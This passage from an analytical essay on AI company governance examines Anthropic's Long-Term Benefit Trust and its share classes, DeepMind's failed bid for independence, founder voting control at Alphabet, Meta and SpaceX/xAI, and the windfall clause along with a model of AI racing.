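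### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders planned something like the trust from the beginning. The company's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic and its lawyers reworked into the trust over the next two years.

Anthropic justified the trust with an argument about externalities, which are a deal's effects on people who had no part in it. Unlike customers and employees, the general public cannot bargain with an AI company, even though the harm to the public could range from economic disruption to "fundamental threats to humanity". Directors of a public benefit corporation may take such harm into account, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a stockholder whose job is to look after the company's mission.

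The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust. It shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Class T stock lets it elect and remove certain directors. Morley and colleagues describe how the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the board within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought that a young company often works best with few people in charge.

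Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive first. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so that fellow trustees regularly reconsider the appointment. The trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

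Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the listing and found that these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but they can put pressure on the directors they elected, or replace them before the board votes, if the notice comes early enough.

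### The stockholders' power to overrule the trust

The 2023 rules included ways to amend the trust in case its design was flawed. The trustees could amend it with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the trust became more powerful. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees.

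Critics saw stockholders' power over the trust as a fatal weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an article from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The title goes further than the evidence, because overruling the trust takes a very large majority, which stockholders cannot easily assemble over every disagreement. But Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. The trustees would have to be careful not to annoy investors if 60% of the shares were enough to abolish the trust, but could mostly ignore them if it took 95%.

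Fried and Reiter distrust guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because investors can end the trust. Their main worry is that trustees will damage the company for no good reason, whereas AI Lab Watch worries that investors will remove trustees for doing their job. OpenAI's crisis of 2023 lends some support to both worries.

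### Filling the seats

Anthropic originally planned for the trust to elect its first director in 2023, but that director, the software executive Jay Kreps, did not join the board until 2024. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, more than a year before the deadline. But the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" when he reviewed whether the trust really elects a majority.

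The majority lasted until May, when Kreps resigned. On 7 October his seat was still empty, according to loops. The trust's other directors were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The remaining three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If these six split evenly, the certificate let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break the tie. The trust did not use its right to a majority for more than four months. Only the trustees could fill the seat, though they may have had difficulty finding a director without conflicts of interest.

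The trust has also had vacancies. Of the original five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was empty in late October.

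Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had held that place. The trust announced his appointment in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and in August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. The trust's rules are meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic while they serve. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to please its executives, and evidently no rule prevented Cuéllar from going directly from the trust to the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee, but a waiting period of a few years would remove the temptation for other trustees.

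Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the LTBT as a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. The current membership supports this description. The four trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, while the original five included Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organization. The trustees' broad experience is useful for choosing directors, but they would need expert advice to judge whether a model is dangerous, preferably from people who do not work for Anthropic.

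### Five classes of stock

The most detailed public account of the company's rules is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A prospectus carries more legal weight than a blog post, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. It describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
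|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share on general matters, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
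| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |

Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Amazon and Google get no votes from their Class N shares, which generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. They could still have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

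Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. The Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote, and Anthropic cannot dilute that majority by issuing more stock. The founders could each give away 98% of their shares and still keep it with about 0.2% of the company between them. They have pledged to give away 80%.

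Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because the founders' majority lets them elect only three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four.

The company says in its prospectus that it gives the founders so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Because the founders cannot lose a shareholder vote, they can turn down profitable work without fearing an investor revolt. But if they make a serious mistake, only the trust's directors are in a position to correct them.

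Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust was supposed to make management more accountable, but its control of the board has allowed a senior manager to help nominate directors. The trustees still make the final choice for the four board seats they elect.

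### A vote to dismiss the chief executive

Suppose the trustees come to believe that Dario Amodei has hidden alarming test results. Only the board, not the trustees or the stockholders, could dismiss him, and the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. If some of the four refused, the trustees could replace them and wait for the new directors to vote. The founders could not use their 50.1% to stop this, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's seats.

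A vacancy in one of the trust's seats would make the outcome less certain. If the three remaining trust directors voted for dismissal, and Amodei and the other two directors voted against it, the motion would fail because a tie defeats it. Under the certificate that loops examined, Amodei could not break a tie on a question in which he had a conflict of interest, but he would not need to. If his conflict kept him out of the meeting, the motion would pass by three votes to two, since Delaware's default rule requires only a majority of the directors present.

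Even after losing his job, Amodei would probably still have a say in how the Class F share votes. The condition reported by Business Standard requires at least three founders to keep a minimum number of shares, not to stay employed. The new chief executive would have to work with a group of founders who elect three directors and might want their colleague back. Staff and suppliers of computing power could also apply the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

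### A vote to drop the mission

Suppose investors propose deleting the public benefit from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. If every Class A share is voted in favour and the founders vote against, the proposal loses by 49.9% to 50.1%.

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. If they cannot agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. With 60% of the Class A votes in favour, the result would be

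(0.60 × 49.9%) + (0.60 × 50.1%) = 60%

and the proposal would pass. In a deadlock, then, the Class A holders decide the matter just as they would in an ordinary company. An argument among seven people could hand investors a decision that the structure normally keeps from them.

But the stockholders could not change the certificate alone, because Delaware law also requires a board resolution, and the trust elects most of the board. If the founders wanted to drop the mission, they could win the stockholder vote by themselves, but when all seven board seats are filled they would still have to persuade at least one director elected by the trust. Requiring both the stockholders and the board to agree is the best protection in the structure. However, it protects only the mission's wording, and directors could still neglect the mission while leaving the certificate unchanged.

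The listing makes it slightly easier to challenge that kind of neglect in court. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it reduces the stock that shareholders need to sue from about $30 billion to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. The legal standard is as lenient to directors as before.

### After the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The Class A holders then control the general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not elect. The board also then divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term.

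Staggered terms are a traditional defence against hostile takeovers because they prevent a buyer from replacing the whole board at once. They add little as long as the trust elects four of the seven directors, since someone who bought every Class A share still could not elect a majority of the board. They would matter much more if the trust lost its power to elect those directors.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to a holder who isn't bound by its mission. Reuters, in a report carried by KSL, found that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But a holder who could choose most of the directors could probably find some who interpreted those provisions loosely.

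Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. At least three of the seven founders could easily remain in their holding company for 20 years. If Anthropic builds transformative AI within that time, the founders will probably still have their majority, so the rules for governing the company after they leave may matter less than they seem to.

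### Who can change the trust now

On 7 October 2026 the trust agreement was still secret, according to loops, as was a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Two weeks later a Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as opaque and its provisions as undisclosed. The prospectus then described the trust's powers more fully, but it remains unclear whether Anthropic has released the agreement itself. A summary is a poor substitute because the company could have left out important details, such as the exact majority needed to abolish the trust.

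Before the listing, the certificate did not allow the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. This led loops to conclude that any power to dismantle the trust must lie in the trust agreement. After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz reports that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why the employees have a class of stock that carries votes on only a few matters.

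If he is right, the listing has changed who can use the failsafe. New investors cannot abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, which answers much of AI Lab Watch's criticism. It also weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. But the power to overrule the trust now belongs to the founders and staff whose work the trust is supposed to oversee.

The employees' votes may do little to check the founders. Anthropic's employees could rally behind a dismissed chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, although those who joined because of the company's safety mission might side with the trustees. The trust is therefore most vulnerable when founders and employees agree on a plan that the trustees oppose.

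### Who has to approve a dangerous release

No publicly known rule requires anyone outside Anthropic's management to approve the release of a risky model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to refer such a decision to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under the prospectus the trustees have no power over daily management or strategy.

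The Wall Street Journal article, however, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This is consistent with the prospectus if the article means that the trust can act through the directors it elects. If not, the prospectus is the better source, because the company is legally responsible for its contents.

The board has a safety and risk committee, and its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both hold trust seats. The board supervises management, so it could forbid a release. But the committee has no publicly known right to halt one by itself, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Directors can intervene only if they hear about a problem in time, and employees made the crucial decisions at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

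In 2023, Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on long-range issues, such as ensuring that its leaders had reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It never meant them to judge individual products. The trustees can shape the leaders' incentives by choosing cautious directors, who then choose and supervise the executives. That could work well for a policy that develops over years, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

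Much therefore depends on the people involved. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last even "in stark tension with profit". Tallarita studies unequal voting rights, which at Anthropic protect the founders from investors but do not oblige the founders to give up profit. Morley and colleagues call the trust a "modest experiment", and Anthropic said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to other companies.

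The experiment may have to work quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the prospectus is to build AI that improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. If the plan succeeds, the company could face several decisions about dangerous new models in the same length of time that the trustees left one board seat empty in 2026.

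## Google DeepMind and other developers without a special charter

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to put the company's mission ahead of its investors, though these bodies work imperfectly. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have no such body, but any of them could still be the first to control transformative AI. Google came closest to having one, because the founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, spent years trying to put their work under independent control.

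### The ethics board of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. The founders also obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance.

The year before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of an investigation by the magazine *1843*. The contract gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Google did not disclose who sat on the board, but all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members.

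On paper, this agreement went further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has today. But the board would gain control only after someone declared that AGI existed. Enforcement was another weakness. After the sale, Google owned the other party to the contract, and a parent company can normally appoint subsidiary directors who will agree to change a contract. The founders could have blocked such a change if the agreement gave them a personal right to enforce it, but its full terms are not public.

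### Six years of talks

DeepMind's leaders were talking with their staff about more independence from Google as early as 2015, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. One idea was to adopt a legal form that nonprofits use. In Britain this is often a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. At one point they proposed a partial spin-off. *Supremacy* (2024), a book by Parmy Olson, who wrote the article, describes a plan for a "global interest company" with a public mission. DeepMind hired an outside lawyer, and its staff drafted rules against using its AI in autonomous weapons or surveillance.

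In April 2021, Hassabis told staff the talks were over. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. The Journal's sources said the proposed structure made no sense for Alphabet, Google's parent company, because Alphabet had invested so much in DeepMind and relied on its research. DeepMind had lost £477 million before tax in 2019.

Google's refusal is easy to defend from a shareholder's point of view. Alphabet would have had to keep paying for research it no longer fully controlled, under trustees whom DeepMind's founders might have helped choose. Those trustees could have been as hard to correct as the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

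The founders also negotiated in the wrong order. Before the sale they could have turned Google down, but afterwards they needed its consent to any new structure. Their main threat was to leave, which would have meant giving up the computers and the code. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a much stronger position in 2025 because it already had legal control and had to satisfy two attorneys general before giving any up. No public official had a similar duty to examine Google's decision.

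In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. The merger made the 2014 agreement, if still in force, harder to apply. If a Gemini model turned out to be AGI, Google could argue that DeepMind had not created it alone.

A disagreement over whether to release such a model would now go from Hassabis to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and then to Alphabet's board. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have enough votes to replace that board.

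### Founders' votes at three companies

xAI did begin with a public mission. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, CNBC later reported from state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own mission. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in preparation for selling shares to the public. xAI therefore now belongs to an ordinary Texas corporation. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, The Next Web (2026) reported.

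In the table below, the votes at Alphabet come from its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg's figures from PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and Musk's from Fortune's report on the planned listing (2026).

| | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX, which owns xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Musk, about 79% |
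| Founders' share of the stock | About 6% together | About 13% | About 42% |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Six of ten directors | Seven of twelve directors | Holders of most Class B votes, meaning Musk |
| Body with a duty to the public | None | None | None |

Meta aims to build "personal superintelligence". Its *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 12 directors standing for election, 11 of them independent. The independent directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his 61% of the votes to elect new directors, who could reappoint him.

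Musk has gone further at SpaceX. He can be removed as chief executive, chairman or director only with the approval of a majority of the Class B votes, according to the clause reprinted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026). Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk controls most of them. A group of pension fund overseers complained in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* reported that Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called the clause "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

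Meta's directors have the formal power to dismiss Zuckerberg, which SpaceX's directors lack over their own chief executive. As founder, Zuckerberg can replace the board, but after a dismissal he would have to overrule his directors in public, and staff, lenders and governments would have time to react.

### Alphabet and the five questions

Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in 2019 but kept the power to choose its leaders. All ten directors stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove them with or without a reason. As long as the two founders agree, their combined 52.7% of the votes decides every seat. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the outcome. If everyone voted, Page would need about 48% of those shareholders' votes to win, and Brin about 52%.

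Page and Brin's combined voting majority at Alphabet is less secure than the majority Anthropic's founders have. A Class B share has ten votes, but it becomes an ordinary share with one vote when its owner sells it. Page and Brin would lose their majority if they sold about 71 million of these shares, just under a tenth of what they hold.

Pichai owns very few shares, so he depends on the board and the founders. The seven independent directors could dismiss him even if Page and Brin objected, though the founders could replace those directors at the next annual meeting.

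Pichai and his managers can halt an AI system, and so can the board, but no separate safety body at Alphabet is publicly known to have that right. In October 2025 the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee, which helps oversee AI-related risks "as needed". A 2026 shareholder proposal to write oversight of AI into a committee's charter, as Microsoft has done, failed. The board had objected that all its directors already oversee AI, which affects nearly everything Google does. That is reasonable, but shareholders will find it harder to hold a committee responsible for missing a warning if its charter does not mention AI.

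Alphabet's profits belong to its shareholders, including employees, whom Google pays partly in nonvoting stock. Pichai has a strong incentive to increase those profits. In March 2026 the board's compensation committee granted him stock with a target value of $126 million, and the amount he receives depends on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compare with those of other large companies. He also received awards tied to the value of Alphabet's self-driving car and drone delivery businesses. The performance conditions Alphabet describes for these awards do not include safety.

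Alphabet's founders can change most of its certificate of incorporation with only the board's agreement and their own votes. Google can change its published AI principles without a vote, and in February 2025 it removed its promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The year before, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. The promise DeepMind's founders obtained in 2014 evidently gave those employees no practical way to stop the contracts.

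Shareholders can sue directors whose failures cost the company money. In 2025 Alphabet settled one such lawsuit over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and create a board committee for risk and compliance. But those shareholders could cite harm to Alphabet itself. Alphabet's rules give the public no claim, and its board promises to represent "the balanced, best interests of the shareholders as a whole".

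### The case for ordinary corporate governance

Defenders of ordinary companies can point to OpenAI's 2023 crisis and to Fried and Reiter's argument that directors should answer to people with money at stake.

This argument works well for Microsoft, where each share has one vote and no founder has a majority. It does not work for Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, because their outside investors cannot replace the board either. In 2025 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share an equal vote. It failed, although the pension plan that sponsored it estimates that 98% of the Class A votes not held by insiders supported it. It failed again in June 2026. These companies have the profit motive of an ordinary business, and their leaders are about as hard to remove as the trustees whom Fried and Reiter distrust.

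Alphabet's board offers a different defence, arguing that the founders' votes protect the company from short-term pressure and let it take on large projects such as AI. Meta's management makes much the same case, according to Boardroom Alpha. The argument has some merit, because a founder who cannot lose his job could hold back a dangerous model and accept the lost revenue. But the share structure makes it just as easy for him to release the model against the advice of his whole safety staff.

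The best argument for ordinary corporate structures is that governments should set the rules for dangerous technology. Voters can replace a government, and a law applies to every laboratory, including those whose founders never wanted a mission. The record so far supports this view. The US government's order of June 2026 took effect immediately, and California's attorney general relied on ordinary law when he sued OpenAI, even though he had negotiated special rules.

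However, officials can act only on what they know, and they may depend on the company they are supposed to regulate. SpaceX runs the world's largest satellite internet network and has major contracts with NASA and the Department of Defense. The government could threaten to cancel those contracts, but it would struggle to manage without SpaceX's rockets.

### One founder in control

The fear that one person might control AGI is older than most of these companies' AI laboratories. In 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should run a for-profit version of it. In an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. He argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to adopt a structure that could make Musk a dictator.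 Musk now has more secure control over xAI than Hassabis has ever had over DeepMind.

That control has some limits. Musk has to obey the law, and he needs engineers, chips and electricity. Staff have also restrained a founder-controlled company before, though such cases are rare. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. But Maven was a small part of Google's business, and Google has since dropped the promise about weapons that it published in response to the protest. This kind of pressure would also weaken as AI took over more of the employees' work.

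Shareholder lawsuits had some effect at Alphabet but may be of little use at SpaceX, whose bylaws send most such suits to arbitration or to a Texas business court that opened only in 2024. In TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*, the law professor Ann Lipton predicts that in most cases "There isn't going to be a lawsuit".

A time limit on founders' extra votes would address part of the problem. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large investors, wants such votes to end within seven years of a stock market listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) objected that Musk's extra votes would continue indefinitely. Under the seven-year limit, Page and Brin would have needed other shareholders' consent to keep their extra votes after 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind,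 and Zuckerberg would have needed it from 2019. If those shareholders had refused, investors could have dismissed either company's leaders for recklessness, but also for being too cautious about a profitable product.

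## The windfall clause and other pledges to share the proceeds

The profits of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX belong to their stockholders, whoever runs the companies. If one of these companies built transformative AI, everyone else would depend on governments to tax the proceeds or on the owners to give some away. A windfall clause is a binding promise to give away a share of profits if they become extraordinarily large. A company would make this promise long before knowing whether it would ever have to pay.

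O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, partly with money from OpenAI. They feared that AI might leave many people unemployable while the shareholders of a few companies collected most of the gains and the political power that comes with them. They thought the clause deserved further study but were "not very confident" that companies should adopt it.

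### The trigger and the rates

The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a windfall. They chose a relative measure because a sum that is enormous today might seem modest after AI has made the world economy much larger.

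Their schedule, which they offer only as an illustration, works like income tax brackets:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm above 0.1%, and the researchers found no company in history that had reached 1%. The 1% rate is roughly what a large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get a company used to paying before the sums become large, which would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended to be bound.

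Suppose a company's profits equal 5% of gross world product. If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, the company earns $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion and 20% of the remaining $4 trillion:

(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 4%) = 0.809% of gross world product

The company gives away $809 billion, or about 16% of its profits, and keeps almost $4.2 trillion before tax. Because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, the company is always better off earning more and never gives away as much as half of its total profits.

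### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues think a company could gain from signing even if it never had to pay. Signing might improve its reputation with customers and with researchers who want to work for a responsible employer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. AI laboratories probably could not save nearly that much, since they compete for a small number of very well-paid people.

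The political motive is probably stronger. A government may be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised to share its gains, and foreign governments would also have a reason not to interfere with it. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, is a loose precedent. It made so much money from the development of the atomic bomb that it worried about nationalization, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

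Signing could also put a company at a disadvantage, because investors might prefer a competitor that had promised nothing. The least public-spirited company would then have the most capital. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies pay in nonvoting shares instead of cash. A company could then raise money by selling new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This would protect those investors at the expense of the people the clause is meant to help.

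### Whether directors may promise so much

Directors of an ordinary company have to act in its interest, so a shareholder might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware law lets corporations donate to charity, and the business judgment rule protects directors who approve donations. But courts there expect a gift to be reasonable, and they use the federal tax deduction for corporate donations as a guide. At the time, that deduction was capped at 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case on the point, the court accepted a gift to a museum that the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

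The 16% in the example above would be near the top of that range. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they estimate the promise's expected cost at $649 million in present terms, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that does not mean they were excessive pay when he received them.

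This argument is good for a company that signs early, but it weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the same payments had a 20% chance of starting in ten years, the same method would give a cost of about $340 billion, which directors could hardly defend as a cheap way to win goodwill. The companies with the safest legal case for signing are therefore the ones least likely to owe anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have more legal room to sign than most companies because they are public benefit corporations.

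Once a company has signed, its shareholders would struggle to stop the payments. Delaware courts rarely cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party, and American courts have traditionally favoured enforcing promises to charity.

### Who would distribute the money

The company would sign its contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and decides how to use it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave most of the distributor's design open but sketch three possible bodies, including a Windfall Trust that would come close to paying everyone a basic income. They doubt that cash alone is the best use of the money. In their view, some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar, and individuals tend to spend too little on goods that everybody shares.

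Divided equally among eight billion people, $809 billion would give each person about $100 a year. That would help a very poor family a great deal but would replace little of a lost salary in a rich country. Divided among Americans only, it would give each person about $2,400. Who counts as a beneficiary affects the size of each payment more than any plausible change to the rates.

To give the people affected some say, the public could elect some of the distributor's leaders, international organizations could influence its spending, or individuals could have the right to challenge it in court. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider giving the company some influence, since it has to agree to the plan. That might persuade more companies to sign, but a company with huge profits would then help decide which causes and countries get the money.

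### Evasion and enforcement

A company could try to avoid payment by moving profits to a subsidiary. The contract can prevent this fairly easily by binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group, wherever it earns them. Paying out all its profits as dividends would not work either, because a company must account for its debts before it pays dividends. If the company sold its AI to a company that had not signed the contract, the sale price would count toward the seller's profits.

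Accounting is a harder problem. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, despite positive cash flow, because a rise in its stock increased the value of notes it owed to investors, as Mowshowitz explains. Under a clause tied to reported profits, it would have owed nothing for that period, even though it was one of the fastest-growing companies in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using market value instead, which is harder for a company to push down without upsetting shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made none.

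A company can also legitimately postpone its profits by spending on growth. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A laboratory that kept putting its income into more computers and faster research could become extremely powerful years before it owed anything under a windfall clause.

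Enforcement would be least reliable when the most money was at stake. A company earning 5% of gross world product would be one of the world's most powerful organizations, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. But the distributor would need that access before the dispute began, because a company prepared to break its promise to share the windfall would probably also withhold the AI.

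### Money without power

A company that paid everything it pledged would still control its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that any shares given to a distributor carry no votes. The public could receive $809 billion a year and still have no say over whether the company sold its system to an army or built a more dangerous one.

One proposed alternative is a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends and votes to the public. The fund would be extremely expensive, and boards can block a buyer who acquires even 10% or 15% of a company. At Alphabet, no buyer of ordinary shares could outvote the founders. Another proposal is for governments to own stakes in AI companies. Those stakes could come with votes, but officials would cast them rather than the public.

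Control of the AI and the sharing of its proceeds are harder to separate than the windfall clause implies. A company that keeps control can use it to reduce what it owes, for instance by giving its AI's services to its owners or allies below cost. Everyone else would then depend on the company's goodwill, which the clause was meant to make unnecessary.

### A model of when rivals join

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether companies racing to build transformative AI would agree to a windfall clause, and whether it would make the race safer. They adapted a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

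Each company in the model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. "Enmity" measures how much a company hates to lose. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. If the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

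safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead over a hated rival therefore produces a very dangerous race.

The clause makes losing less painful, because part of the prize goes to the same good causes whoever wins. If the companies pledge a share p of the prize, and regard the donation as d times as bad as a disaster, then

new enmity = old enmity × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pd)

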